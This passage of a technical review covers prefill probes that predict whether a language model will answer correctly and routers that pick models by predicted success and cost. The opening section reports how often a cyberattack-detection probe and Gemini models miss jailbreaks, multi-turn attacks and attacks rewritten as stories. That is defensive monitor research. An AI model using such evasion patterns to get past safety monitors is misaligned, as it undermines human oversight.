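| Acceptable security questions flagged | 6.7 | 14.1 | 25.5 |
| Acceptable security conversations flagged | 11.5 | 19.7 | 14.8 |
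| Short attacks missed | 8.6 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 3.0 | 6.1 | 55.4 |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3 | 13.5 | 27.4 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4 | 8.7 | 10.6 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5 | 20.7 | 41.8 |
| Overall weighted error | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Overall, the probe ranked between the two language models and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It wrongly flagged fewer security questions than either model, but it missed about twice as many multi-turn and rewritten attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

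Even these results would not justify refusing requests on the probe's score alone. If 1,000 of a million short requests were attacks, the probe would flag about 914 of the attacks and 6,993 ordinary requests, so only 11.6 per cent of flagged requests would be attacks. The probe is also almost ten times as likely to flag an acceptable security question as an ordinary request.

Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a two-stage system with two thresholds. A request that the probe scores below the lower threshold passes, and one above the upper threshold counts as an attack. Only requests between the two go to the language model. Anthropic's system instead sends every exchange above the probe's single threshold to the second stage. Google's version avoids running the language model on the clearest cases, but the language model can't correct the probe when an acceptable request scores above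 the upper threshold.

Passing about 8 per cent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a two-stage system can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. That is less than the twelfth expected from checking 8 per cent of requests if each cost the same, so the two figures may come from different thresholds, or the requests passed on may be shorter than average. Many of the estimates have wide error margins, so the advantage over Flash alone is less certain than the saving in cost.

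Google has since put probes for detecting cyberattacks into public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this work. They do not report how many production requests the probes flag, so the rate cannot be compared with Anthropic's 0.05 per cent.

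## Predicting a wrong answer from the prompt

A gate can also estimate whether the model will answer correctly. If the chance of success looks low, the system can reroute or decline the question instead of decoding an answer it would have to replace. IntroLM makes this prediction with a trained test token. Most of the probes in this section use only the prompt's hidden states, and researchers disagree about whether such probes detect something about the model's own knowledge or only that the question looks hard.

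### Success rate as the target

Many services sample answers at random from the model's probabilities, so the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A natural target for the probe is therefore the success rate, the probability that a sampled answer is correct. Developers estimate it by sampling K answers:

success rate ≈ number of correct answers / K.

If 7 of 10 sampled answers are correct, the estimated probability of a correct answer is 0.7, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.14. A developer who sampled only one answer would have labelled the question "wrong" with probability 0.3. Among 1,000 training questions like this one, the developer would label about 300 "wrong", although nothing distinguishes them from the other 700.

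Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, avoids this randomness but can misrepresent the success rate. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) describe the extreme cases in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*. For example, a model might give the correct answer a probability of 20 per cent and sixteen wrong answers 5 per cent each. The most likely answer is correct, but four out of five sampled answers would be wrong on average.

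The target also depends on how the service produces its answers. If each sampled answer independently has a 0.7 chance of being correct, the most common of five answers is correct at least 84 per cent of the time, and at least one of the five is correct 99.8 per cent of the time. A probe trained to predict one of these outcomes may be badly calibrated for another.

### Human difficulty and the model's own success

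In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven open models. They ran the largest, GPT-OSS-20B, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how much it writes before answering. The other six were a reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B), two Qwen2.5 models for mathematics, two for programming and a small general one. The questions came from GSM8K (school word problems), three sets of competition mathematics (MATH, AMC and the harder AIME) and LiveCodeBench (programming). They estimated success rates by sampling 5 answers per question from GPT-OSS-20B and 50 from the Qwen mathematics models.

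Each linear probe reads one hidden state at one of the template tokens that end the prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues chose the layer and token on validation questions, then tested the chosen probe once on separate questions. They compared it with two text-only baselines, the prompt's word count and a linear model fitted to TF-IDF scores. A word's TF-IDF score rises with its frequency in the prompt and its rarity in the whole collection.

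The AMC problems have difficulty scores estimated from secondary-school students' results, so the same hidden states can be tested as predictors of both human difficulty and the model's own success rate. The table gives the rank correlation between prediction and target, which is 1 if the problems are in the same order under both and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Target and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
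|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, TF-IDF | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty, length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Model's success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, TF-IDF | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Model's success rate, length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

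The probes predict which problems students find hard much better than which ones the model gets wrong. Part of the gap comes from the labels, because five samples allow only six possible success rates and many problems tie at five out of five at high effort. But probes on the Qwen models still reached only 0.64 with 50 samples per problem, so label noise can't explain the whole gap.

At every effort level, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty scores did. This is good evidence that a developer should collect labels from the model rather than rely on human ratings. But TF-IDF also predicts the success rate to some extent without using hidden states, so the result doesn't show that the information is available only inside the model.

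### The effect of longer reasoning

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B falls from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while accuracy rises from 86.6 to 92.0 per cent. Here the target is whether the most common of five answers is correct. However, the accuracy figures are for MATH alone, whereas the AUROC is an average over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025. The results for each dataset look quite different:

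| Dataset | Test problems | Accuracy, low → high effort (%) | AUROC of linear probe, low → high | AUROC of MLP, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6 → 92.0 | 0.848 → 0.855 | 0.831 → 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0 → 94.4 | 0.767 → 0.680 | 0.763 → 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0 → 93.3 | 0.731 → 0.375 | 0.769 → 0.858 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 2,975 | 60.3 → 83.7 | 0.793 → 0.691 | same values listed |

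On MATH, the signal did not weaken. Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME, where the model solved 28 of the 30 problems at high effort, so the AUROC depends on how the probe ranked two failures. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The best evidence that longer reasoning weakens the signal comes from AMC, which has almost 3,000 problems. AUROC fell by 0.10 there, and the rank correlation with the success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

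There is little reason to expect a nonlinear probe to solve the problem. An MLP recovers most of the loss on average, with an AUROC of 0.76 at high effort compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that reasoning leaves the information in the hidden states but in a form that a linear probe can't separate. However, the MLP's advantage comes entirely from the two AIME failures. At high effort, it did worse than the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K, and its correlation with the success rate on AMC was only 0.11. The AMC values are identical for the two probes, which may be a copying error.

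A simpler explanation for the decline is that reasoning fixes the predictable failures. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, of which 40 look hard. At low effort it fails 18 of the hard-looking questions and 2 of the others. A score based only on whether a question looks hard has an AUROC of 0.81. At high effort the model fails 3 of the hard-looking questions and the same 2 others, and the same score's AUROC drops to 0.61. The remaining failures may come from slips partway through a long calculation, after the gate has run.

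Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-20B writes more on problems that students find hard, including ones it solves reliably. A long chain of reasoning is therefore a poor predictor of a wrong answer.

### Routing by predicted success

Lugoloobi and colleagues then used the probes to choose among five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the three effort levels of GPT-OSS-20B. For each question, the router picks the option with the highest value of

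predicted chance of success − λ × cost,

where the cost is an option's average cost, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a small model has a predicted chance of 0.75 and a cost of 0, while a large one has 0.95 and 1. With λ = 0.1 the large model wins by 0.85 to 0.75, and with λ = 0.5 the small one wins by 0.75 to 0.45.

The table shows results on the 5,000 MATH test problems, with five answers per problem and costs based on a commercial provider's prices. The calculation for λ = 0.1 includes the cost of processing the prompt in every candidate model.

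| Method | Accuracy (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone | 82.7 | 3.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort alone | 91.4 | 11.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort alone | 92.0 | 40.00 |
| Router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7 | 10.35 |
| Router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1 | 12.56 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.0 | 28.37 |
| Perfect choice for each problem | 95.7 | 6.37 |

At λ = 0.1, the router matches the accuracy of high effort at 69 per cent lower cost, which is the basis for the paper's claim that it saves up to 70 per cent. But using medium effort for every problem already costs 71 per cent less than high effort and loses only 0.6 points of accuracy, so most of the saving doesn't require a router. Compared with medium effort, the router at λ = 0.2 costs 12 per cent less and gets about 15 more problems right, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

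On AIME 2025, the router got 28 answers right, the same number as high effort, and cost about a third less. On GSM8K, routing had no advantage, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone matched the router's 94.5 per cent accuracy for $0.43 instead of $0.47.

The router runs prefill on every candidate model, whereas a gate runs it on only one. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested a simpler version in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers a question if its predicted chance of success is at least 0.6, and otherwise passes it to GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. This matched the accuracy of using GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort alone and cost 17 per cent less. That figure is a more realistic guide than the router's savings to what a single gate can save.

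### Checking before and after the answer

Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained probes to predict hallucinations, by which they mean confident but factually wrong answers. For each prompt, they sampled ten answers and used the share of wrong ones as a soft target, a label that can take any value from 0 to 1. The usual probe loss still applies, with its two cases weighted by the target y:

−y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

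When 3 of 10 answers are wrong, y is 0.3 and the loss is lowest at p = 0.3. If the label came from only one answer and that answer was correct, y would be 0 and training would push p towards 0.

They prove that the share of wrong answers is the most precise unbiased estimate of the error probability if the samples are independent and the answers are graded correctly. They also derive a bound on the probe's error, in which the sampling noise shrinks as 1/√(mN), where m is the number of prompts and N is the number of answers per prompt. Sampling ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts gives the same noise term as sampling one answer to each of 10,000, but the larger set of prompts covers more kinds of question. Soft targets are therefore most useful when prompts are scarce.

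Their attention probe takes a learned weighted average of the prompt tokens' hidden states. Meyoyan and Del Corro's scoring gate does the same, but it limits how much weight one token can receive, and the probe doesn't. They tested the probe on five models with up to 9 billion parameters and three datasets of questions with a supporting passage. The table gives AUROC averaged over the models.

| Dataset | Averaged tokens, single label, before the answer | Attention, single label, before | Attention, soft target, before | Attention, soft target, after |
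|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.629 | 0.749 | 0.780 | 0.823 |
| Natural Questions | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.729 | 0.733 |
| HotpotQA | 0.577 | 0.622 | 0.650 | 0.715 |

Choosing which tokens to read helped more than improving the labels. Soft targets added 0.02 to 0.03 on average. For two models on HotpotQA, however, the two kinds of label gave scores identical to the last printed digit, which is unusual for separately trained probes. Waiting for the answer added almost nothing on Natural Questions, 0.04 on SQuAD and 0.07 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Waiting also requires decoding every answer, including the ones the system will throw away.

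Soft targets can also make predictions worse. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, they lowered the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.744 to 0.570. Miftakhova and Zaytsev link this to single-token answers, but their theory doesn't explain such a large drop. On RAGTruth, which has long answers, attention probes scored about as poorly after the answer (0.56 to 0.65) as before it (0.56 to 0.67).

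In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) instead insert a few learned vectors into the model's input, as if they were extra tokens, and train them together with a linear probe. With five vectors and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the method has about 25,000 trainable parameters. They tested it on three Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using TriviaQA, GSM8K and MedQA's medical exam questions.

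PEP applied before the answer was generated beat an ordinary linear probe applied after it in 8 of 9 combinations of model and dataset. This comparison changes both the probe and the time of the check, so it shows that learned vectors can make up for not having the answer, but not that the answer contains no useful information. When both methods were applied to the finished answer, PEP had a higher AUROC, by up to 0.11.

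PEP is less practical for a gate when its vectors are placed at the beginning of the input, because the model then can't reuse the cache for its normal answer. A question placed before the prompt has the same drawback. In Mrykhin and Malykh's search, which used the after-answer setting, placing the vectors only at the beginning worked best in 6 of 9 cases, and placing them only at the end worked best in one.

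### Self-knowledge or recognition of difficulty

A probe could do well just by recognising the topic, so these results do not establish that a model represents its own likelihood of failure. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of science questions and 40 per cent of history questions correctly, and a test has equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only the subject would reach an AUROC of 0.77, although it could not predict which questions within a subject the model would get wrong.

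Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, found this and other shortcuts in common test sets. Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess than open ones, so the format alone predicts success. Some datasets accept only one of several correct answers, such as "physics" for Daniel Bernoulli's field, and a probe can learn which kinds of question have this problem. To isolate the model's contribution, they estimate how well a predictor would do from the question alone and subtract this from its full score. They conclude that existing methods depend heavily on the question. The subtraction credits any overlapping information to the question, so it may underestimate the model's contribution.

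A direct test is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) did this for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe uses the difference between the average hidden states of questions the model answered correctly and those it answered wrongly. The text classifier uses embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) from a separate OpenAI model. They trained both on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions and also asked each model to state its confidence. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six models.

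| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On familiar questions, the text classifier did better than the probe for five of the six models, so a high AUROC on TriviaQA is not evidence of self-knowledge. The probe transferred much better to other factual questions and simple arithmetic, which suggests that it relies less on the subjects and wording of TriviaQA. Neither method predicted success on GSM8K much better than chance.

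Better transfer still doesn't prove that the information is private to the model. Among correct answers about birth years, the probe for one model gave its highest scores to those about Darwin and Einstein. It may be detecting how famous a person is, which another model could also detect.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's hidden states contain private information about its own success. If they do, a probe trained on them should predict the model's errors better than a probe trained on a different model's hidden states. Across Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage on full test sets. The models were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematical ones, so information about one model's success also predicts another's.

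Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other wrongly. On factual questions, the model's own hidden states gave a small advantage that grew in the deeper layers, but they gave none in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues interpret the advantage as a trace of whether the model has retrieved a particular fact. When the comparison also included Qwen3-32B, most of the advantages on factual questions were 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers. The relative gains reported with these figures imply that the model's own probe scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, even at its best layer. The model's hidden states do seem to hold private information about its errors, but the signal is too weak to decide which requests to reject or reroute.

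IntroLM predicted a smaller model's errors almost as well as that model predicted its own. Similarly, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did no better than other models trained on the same data, although it tested written claims about behaviour rather than the correctness of answers.

Recognising difficulty is useful to an operator as long as the questions stay similar, but may be less useful when the subject changes. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained PEP and the linear probe on two of their datasets and tested them on the third, PEP's AUROC was 0.52 to 0.63 and the linear probe's was 0.51 to 0.57. Transfer within mathematics is better but uneven. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe trained on MATH scored 0.72 on GSM8K, close to the 0.77 of a probe trained on GSM8K itself. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, a probe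 trained on GSM8K scored 0.54 on MATH, compared with 0.85 for one trained on MATH. Before deploying a gate, an operator should compare it with a text classifier on the service's own questions, because a classifier that does equally well can reroute a request before prefill starts.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a 2026 paper, found a form of self-monitoring that remains after controlling for question difficulty. Hidden states from early in a model's written reasoning could distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same question, although across different questions they predicted correctness little better than difficulty alone. A gate can't use the within-question signal because all attempts at a question share the same hidden states before decoding. If 7 of 10 sampled answers would be correct, the gate can at best estimate a 0.7 chance of success, but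 it can't predict whether the next one will be correct.

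## Choosing a fallback model

When a gate reroutes a question, the operator has to decide which model should receive it. The strongest model may cost thirty times as much as a smaller one that would also answer correctly. A router makes this choice for each request by weighing each model's chance of answering correctly against its cost.

### The decision rule

Milios and Pal (2026), in *Scout Before You Route*, choose the model with the highest value of

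V × p − c,

where p is the model's predicted chance of answering correctly, c is the predicted cost of its answer and V is the value of a correct answer in the same currency. Dividing by V gives the rule that Lugoloobi and colleagues used, p − λ × c with λ = 1/V, except that they first rescaled the costs.

Suppose a router makes these predictions for one question. The last three columns give V × p − c in cents, with the highest value in bold.

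| Model | Predicted success | Predicted cost (cents) | V = 1 cent | V = 10 cents | V = 100 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 0.1 | **0.5** | 5.9 | 59.9 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.2 | **7.4** | 79.4 |
| Large | 0.90 | 3.0 | −2.1 | 6.0 | **87.0** |

The medium model costs 0.5 cents more than the small one and adds 0.2 to the chance of success, so it is the better choice when V exceeds 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 cents. The large model is better than the medium one when V exceeds 2.4 / 0.1 = 24 cents. Some models are not the best choice at any V. For example, a fourth model with a success rate of 0.82 and a cost of 2.5 cents would be better than the medium model only when V exceeds 95 cents, and at that point the large model is already better than both.

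If one of the candidates has already run prefill for the gate, it only needs to decode, while any other model must first process the prompt itself.

### Declining, searching or asking a person

The basic rule gives a wrong answer the same value as no answer. If wrong answers do harm, the operator can add a loss W for each one:

V × p − W × (1 − p) − c.

Declining to answer scores zero, or less if the operator adds a penalty for disappointing the user. If declining scores zero, another option is better only if its p exceeds (W + c) / (V + W).

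A second invented example has a harder question and three more options. All amounts are in cents.

| Option | Predicted success | Cost | Score if V = 10, W = 20 | Score if V = 1,000, W = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 | 0.1 | −11.1 | −1,100.1 |
| Medium model | 0.40 | 0.6 | −8.6 | −800.6 |
| Large model | 0.50 | 3.0 | −8.0 | −503.0 |
| Medium model with document search | 0.85 | 1.5 | **4.0** | 548.5 |
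| Person | 0.95 | 200 | −191.5 | **650.0** |
| Decline | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When little is at stake, searching for documents is the best option, but if the operator has no relevant documents, the system should decline, because even the large model's expected losses exceed its expected benefits. When a correct answer is worth ten dollars and a wrong one costs twenty, paying a person two dollars to answer is worthwhile. Those two dollars can include the value of the user's waiting time. Document search needs a separate predictor of success, trained on answers the model gave with documents, because searching helps only if the collection contains the answer.

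The following experiments test routers that choose only among models. They do not test whether a probe can also decide when to decline, search or ask a person.

Because the rule multiplies p by an amount of money, the probabilities must be accurate in value as well as in ranking. If the large model's true probability in the first example were 0.80 instead of 0.90, spending the extra 2.4 cents would bring no benefit. Milios and Pal correct their probe with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the probe's scores on separate questions with known outcomes.

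### Using one model's prefill to predict another's success

A router that ran prefill on every candidate would process each prompt many times. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, instead uses one model's hidden states to predict whether each candidate will succeed. In the paper's terms, the encoder is the model that processes the prompt, and the targets are the models that might answer it. Developers train a separate classifier for each target to predict success from the encoder's hidden states, using grades of the target's answers as labels. The method needs only answers from the targets, so it works for closed models whose hidden states are unavailable.

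The same hidden state can give different predictions for different targets. Suppose the state has just two numbers. The first rises with a question's difficulty, and the second is 1 for programming questions and 0 for others. A fairly hard programming question has the state (0.5, 1). Target A's classifier has weights (−2, 1) and a constant of 1, so its logit is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 and the predicted success is 0.73. Target B's classifier has weights (−1, −2) and a constant of 2, so its logit is −0.5 and the predicted success is 0.38. Training gave B's classifier a low second weight because B often failed at programming.

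The encoder doesn't need access to the target's own hidden states. Several models in the NVIDIA study served as both encoder and target, and the table compares the AUROC for predicting their success from two sources of hidden states.

| Target | From the target's own hidden states | From Qwen3.5-122B's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 30B | 0.750 | 0.883 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.804 | 0.862 |
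| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.826 | 0.886 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 0.856 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.890 | 0.892 |

The other model's hidden states were better in every case, sometimes by a wide margin. This fits the earlier finding that a model's hidden states contain little private information about its errors. Size alone does not explain which encoders work well, because Qwen3.5-35B predicted every target better than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. An operator can therefore choose an encoder based on how well it predicts and how much it costs. The one advantage of using a model that might also answer, as IntroLM does, is that it can reuse its cache if the router selects it.

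### NVIDIA's LLM Router

Varshney and colleagues consider only the upper half of the encoder's layers. They compress each hidden state to between 50 and 300 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the states vary most. To choose a layer, they use Fisher separability:

J = (squared distance between the two class averages) / (total variance within the two classes).

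The two classes are questions the target answered correctly and questions it answered wrongly. If one layer's class averages are (2, 1) and (0, 1), the squared distance between them is 4, and dividing by a total variance of 4 gives a J of 1. Another layer with the same averages but a total variance of 16 has a J of 0.25, because its classes overlap more.

This measure identified the best layer, or one almost as good, for every encoder, but using the selected layer instead of the final one raised average AUROC by at most 0.017.

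The compressed features selected for all the targets then enter a single MLP with one output per target. Training the outputs together lets the network use what it learns about one model's failures to predict another's. Varshney and colleagues train ten copies from different random starting points, keep the five with the lowest validation loss and average their predictions. They estimate each target's cost by multiplying its price per output token by its median output length on the training questions, then adding the price of the prompt.

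They tested the router on three pools of models. The frontier pool has 11 entries, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a commercial router, and the small pool has 20 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The answers for both pools come from *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark for routers. The mixed pool has nine models, from GPT-OSS-20B to Claude Opus 4.6, evaluated on three benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

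The baselines choose a model from the text alone. Most use embeddings from a separate model, for instance to find similar training questions and check which targets answered them correctly. Varshney and colleagues tried more than 1,300 configurations and report the best of each type. A perfect router, which picks a correct model whenever one exists, sets the upper limit.

| | Frontier pool | Small pool | Mixed pool |
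|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of best single model (%) | 65.4 | 71.2 | 82.2 |
| Accuracy of perfect router (%) | 89.3 | 92.0 | 89.4 |
| Gain of LLM Router over best single model (points) | 10.9 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Gain of best text-based router (points) | 8.3 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Share of the gap to a perfect router that LLM Router closed (%) | 45.6 | 20.4 | 17.3 |
| LLM Router's saving against the most expensive model (%) | 74.3 | 64.2 | 29.3 |

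In the main result, from the frontier pool, LLM Router closed 45.58 per cent of the gap and cost 74.31 per cent less than the most expensive model. Without a router, though, an operator would probably use the most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. At its most accurate setting, LLM Router cost 50.9 per cent less than Gemini 2.5 Pro and was more accurate.

The best text-based router already gained 8.3 points of accuracy, so hidden states account for only part of the 10.9-point gain. LLM Router's lead in peak accuracy over the strongest text-based design was statistically clear only in the frontier pool. In the mixed pool, the two were practically equal. On 52.5 per cent of that pool's questions, all nine models were correct, so the choice of model didn't matter.

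In the cost analysis of the frontier pool, the encoder accounted for 0.76 per cent of the total cost. The encoder, Qwen3.5-35B, processed an average of 1,273 prompt tokens per question at a cost of $0.0002, while the selected model's answer cost $0.027. The encoder's share is low because frontier models write long, expensive answers, and it would be higher with cheaper target models.

The training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so these results overstate how well the routers would handle new kinds of request. Varshney and colleagues tested this in two ways on the mixed pool. A router trained only on science and technology questions from MMLU-Pro scored 0.7 points lower on humanities and social science questions than one trained on the full data. When they removed Humanity's Last Exam from training, LLM Router's accuracy on its questions fell from 44.3 to 32.9 per cent,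 and that of GraphRouter, one of the text-based designs, fell from 50.0 to 32.9 per cent.

### Predicting the cost of an answer

LLM Router assumes that a model's answers all have the same length. On LiveCodeBench, the longest tenth of a reasoning model's answers were at least 11 to 121 times as long as the shortest tenth, depending on the model. A single median price therefore makes questions with short answers look too expensive and questions with long answers look too cheap.

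Suppose V is 1 cent. A cheap model has a predicted success of 0.7 and a cost of 0.1 cents, and a strong model has a predicted success of 0.9 and a median cost of 0.4 cents. If the router uses the median cost, it always chooses the cheap model, which scores 0.6 against the strong model's 0.5. If the router instead used the strong model's actual cost on a particular question, and that cost was only 0.1 cents, it would choose the strong model, which would score 0.8 against 0.6.

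Milios and Pal predict success and output length from the prefill of a small model, Qwen3-4B, which they call the scout and which generates no text. They take the last token's hidden state and the average over all tokens at eight layers, then fit two linear probes for each candidate model, one for success and one for the logarithm of the output length.

Predicting the logarithm of answer length stops a few very long answers from dominating the training, but converting the prediction back to tokens underestimates the average length. For two similar questions with answers of 1,000 and 9,000 tokens, the average logarithm corresponds to 3,000 tokens, although the true average is 5,000. The actual lengths are 1/3 and 3 times the converted value, and multiplying 3,000 by the average of these ratios, about 1.67, gives 5,000. Milios and Pal apply this correction, called smearing, and multiply the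 result by the candidate's price per token.

They tested five candidates: GPT-OSS-20B at low and medium reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B at medium and high effort, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows how much less the router spent than a router that used the same success predictions but median pricing, at equal accuracy. All figures are percentages. The last column compares the length probe with a simpler method that estimates length from predicted success, assuming that questions a model is likely to fail also produce long answers.

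| Dataset | Saving with perfect knowledge of cost | Saving with the scout's prediction | Scout's saving against length estimated from success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 60.6 | 33.0 | 15.3 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 51.9 | 31.5 | −3.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.1 | 27.8 | 3.2 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (mixed reasoning) | 38.1 | 23.5 | 22.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.0 | 23.4 | 18.4 |
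| APPS (programming) | 34.4 | 16.8 | −2.2 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 29.2 | 14.9 | 4.3 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 35.8 | 9.4 | −0.8 |
| BigCodeBench (programming with libraries) | 10.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The scout saved 9.4 to 33.0 per cent on eight of the nine datasets. It saved almost nothing on BigCodeBench, where solutions are short and similar in length, so even perfect knowledge of the cost would save little. Answers to CodeContests problems vary widely in length, but none of the methods tested could predict much of that variation from the prompt.

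An operator may not need a separate length probe for mathematics and programming, because harder problems generally take longer and predicted success works nearly as well. The probe is clearly worth adding for MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, where difficulty is only weakly related to length.

The savings depend on which candidate models are available. The saving on LiveCodeBench fell from 27.8 to 6.5 per cent without GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort, which was the cheapest model on most datasets. With five models that do not reason before answering, the saving was 12.1 per cent on LiveCodeBench and 0.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro.

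Milios and Pal conclude that savings stop growing when the scout reaches about 2 billion parameters, and that a scout above 4 billion costs more than it adds. Among the original Qwen3 models, the saving on LiveCodeBench was 24.1 per cent with 0.6 billion parameters, 27.6 with 1.7 billion and 28.8 with 14 billion. On Omni-MATH, the 14-billion scout saved slightly less than the 1.7-billion one. The candidate models in their study cost well under a dollar per million output tokens, so a larger scout's own cost matters more than it would with NVIDIA's frontier models.

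### Whether routers only recognise the task type

If one model is best at mathematics and another at programming, a router can score well just by detecting the subject. An operator could then replace the router with a fixed table that assigns one model to each task type. The table needs no hidden states, and the application often already knows the task type.

Li and colleagues provide evidence for this objection from 21 datasets and 33 models. The best routers had similar accuracy, close to that of a table that assigns each dataset its most accurate model. Replacing the routers' embedding models with much weaker ones made no significant difference. Several routers, including the commercial service OpenRouter, did worse than the best single model. Li and colleagues did not test routers that, like NVIDIA's, use an encoder's hidden states.

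In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) tested 14 recent models on 294 questions from seven task types in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran each question twice and counted it as correct only if the model got it right both times. The best single model answered 245 questions correctly, and a perfect router would have answered 29 more. Assigning one model to each task type gained 21 of those 29, and choosing separately for each language gained another 2, leaving only 6 for a router that looks at individual requests.

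The table's share is probably too high because Lee chose the best model for each task type using the same questions he scored it on. With 14 models and only 42 questions per type, some models will have won by luck. Each task type also came from a single source, so the result could reflect differences between datasets. Lee changed nothing between the two runs, yet 5.37 per cent of the individual scores changed, so a difference of a few questions is hard to distinguish from noise.

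The objection applies to LLM Router. Varshney and colleagues trained and tested it on the same benchmarks, and did not compare it with a table that assigns one model to each benchmark. The text-based methods they compared it with could also recognise the benchmarks, so its 2.6-point lead over them in the frontier pool probably reflects more than task recognition. But task recognition could still account for most of the 10.9-point gain.

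Milios and Pal tested the objection for cost by mixing questions from all nine of their datasets. Routing with a separate median price for each model on each benchmark saved 12.2 per cent compared with using one median price per model. The scout saved 31.8 per cent against the same baseline, without being given the benchmark labels. Averaged over ten training runs, routing with the scout cost 22.4 per cent less than routing with the benchmark medians (95 per cent confidence interval 16.5 to 27.6). The scout also saved 9.9 per cent more than a method that was given the benchmark and estimated length from predicted success.

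This is strong evidence that the scout's hidden states contain information about length that the task type does not. The comparison does not test whether the same is true for success, because every router used the same success predictions.

Results within single datasets help show whether a router can distinguish between individual questions, because a table with one model per benchmark would send every question in a dataset to the same model. Milios and Pal compared their router with a random mix, which sends fixed shares of the questions to different models. At equal accuracy, the router spent 15 to 47 per cent less than the mix on six datasets and about the same on the other three. Part of this advantage depended on predicting cost. When the router used median costs instead of predicted ones, the same success predictions no longer beat the random mix on MMLU-Pro or AIME.

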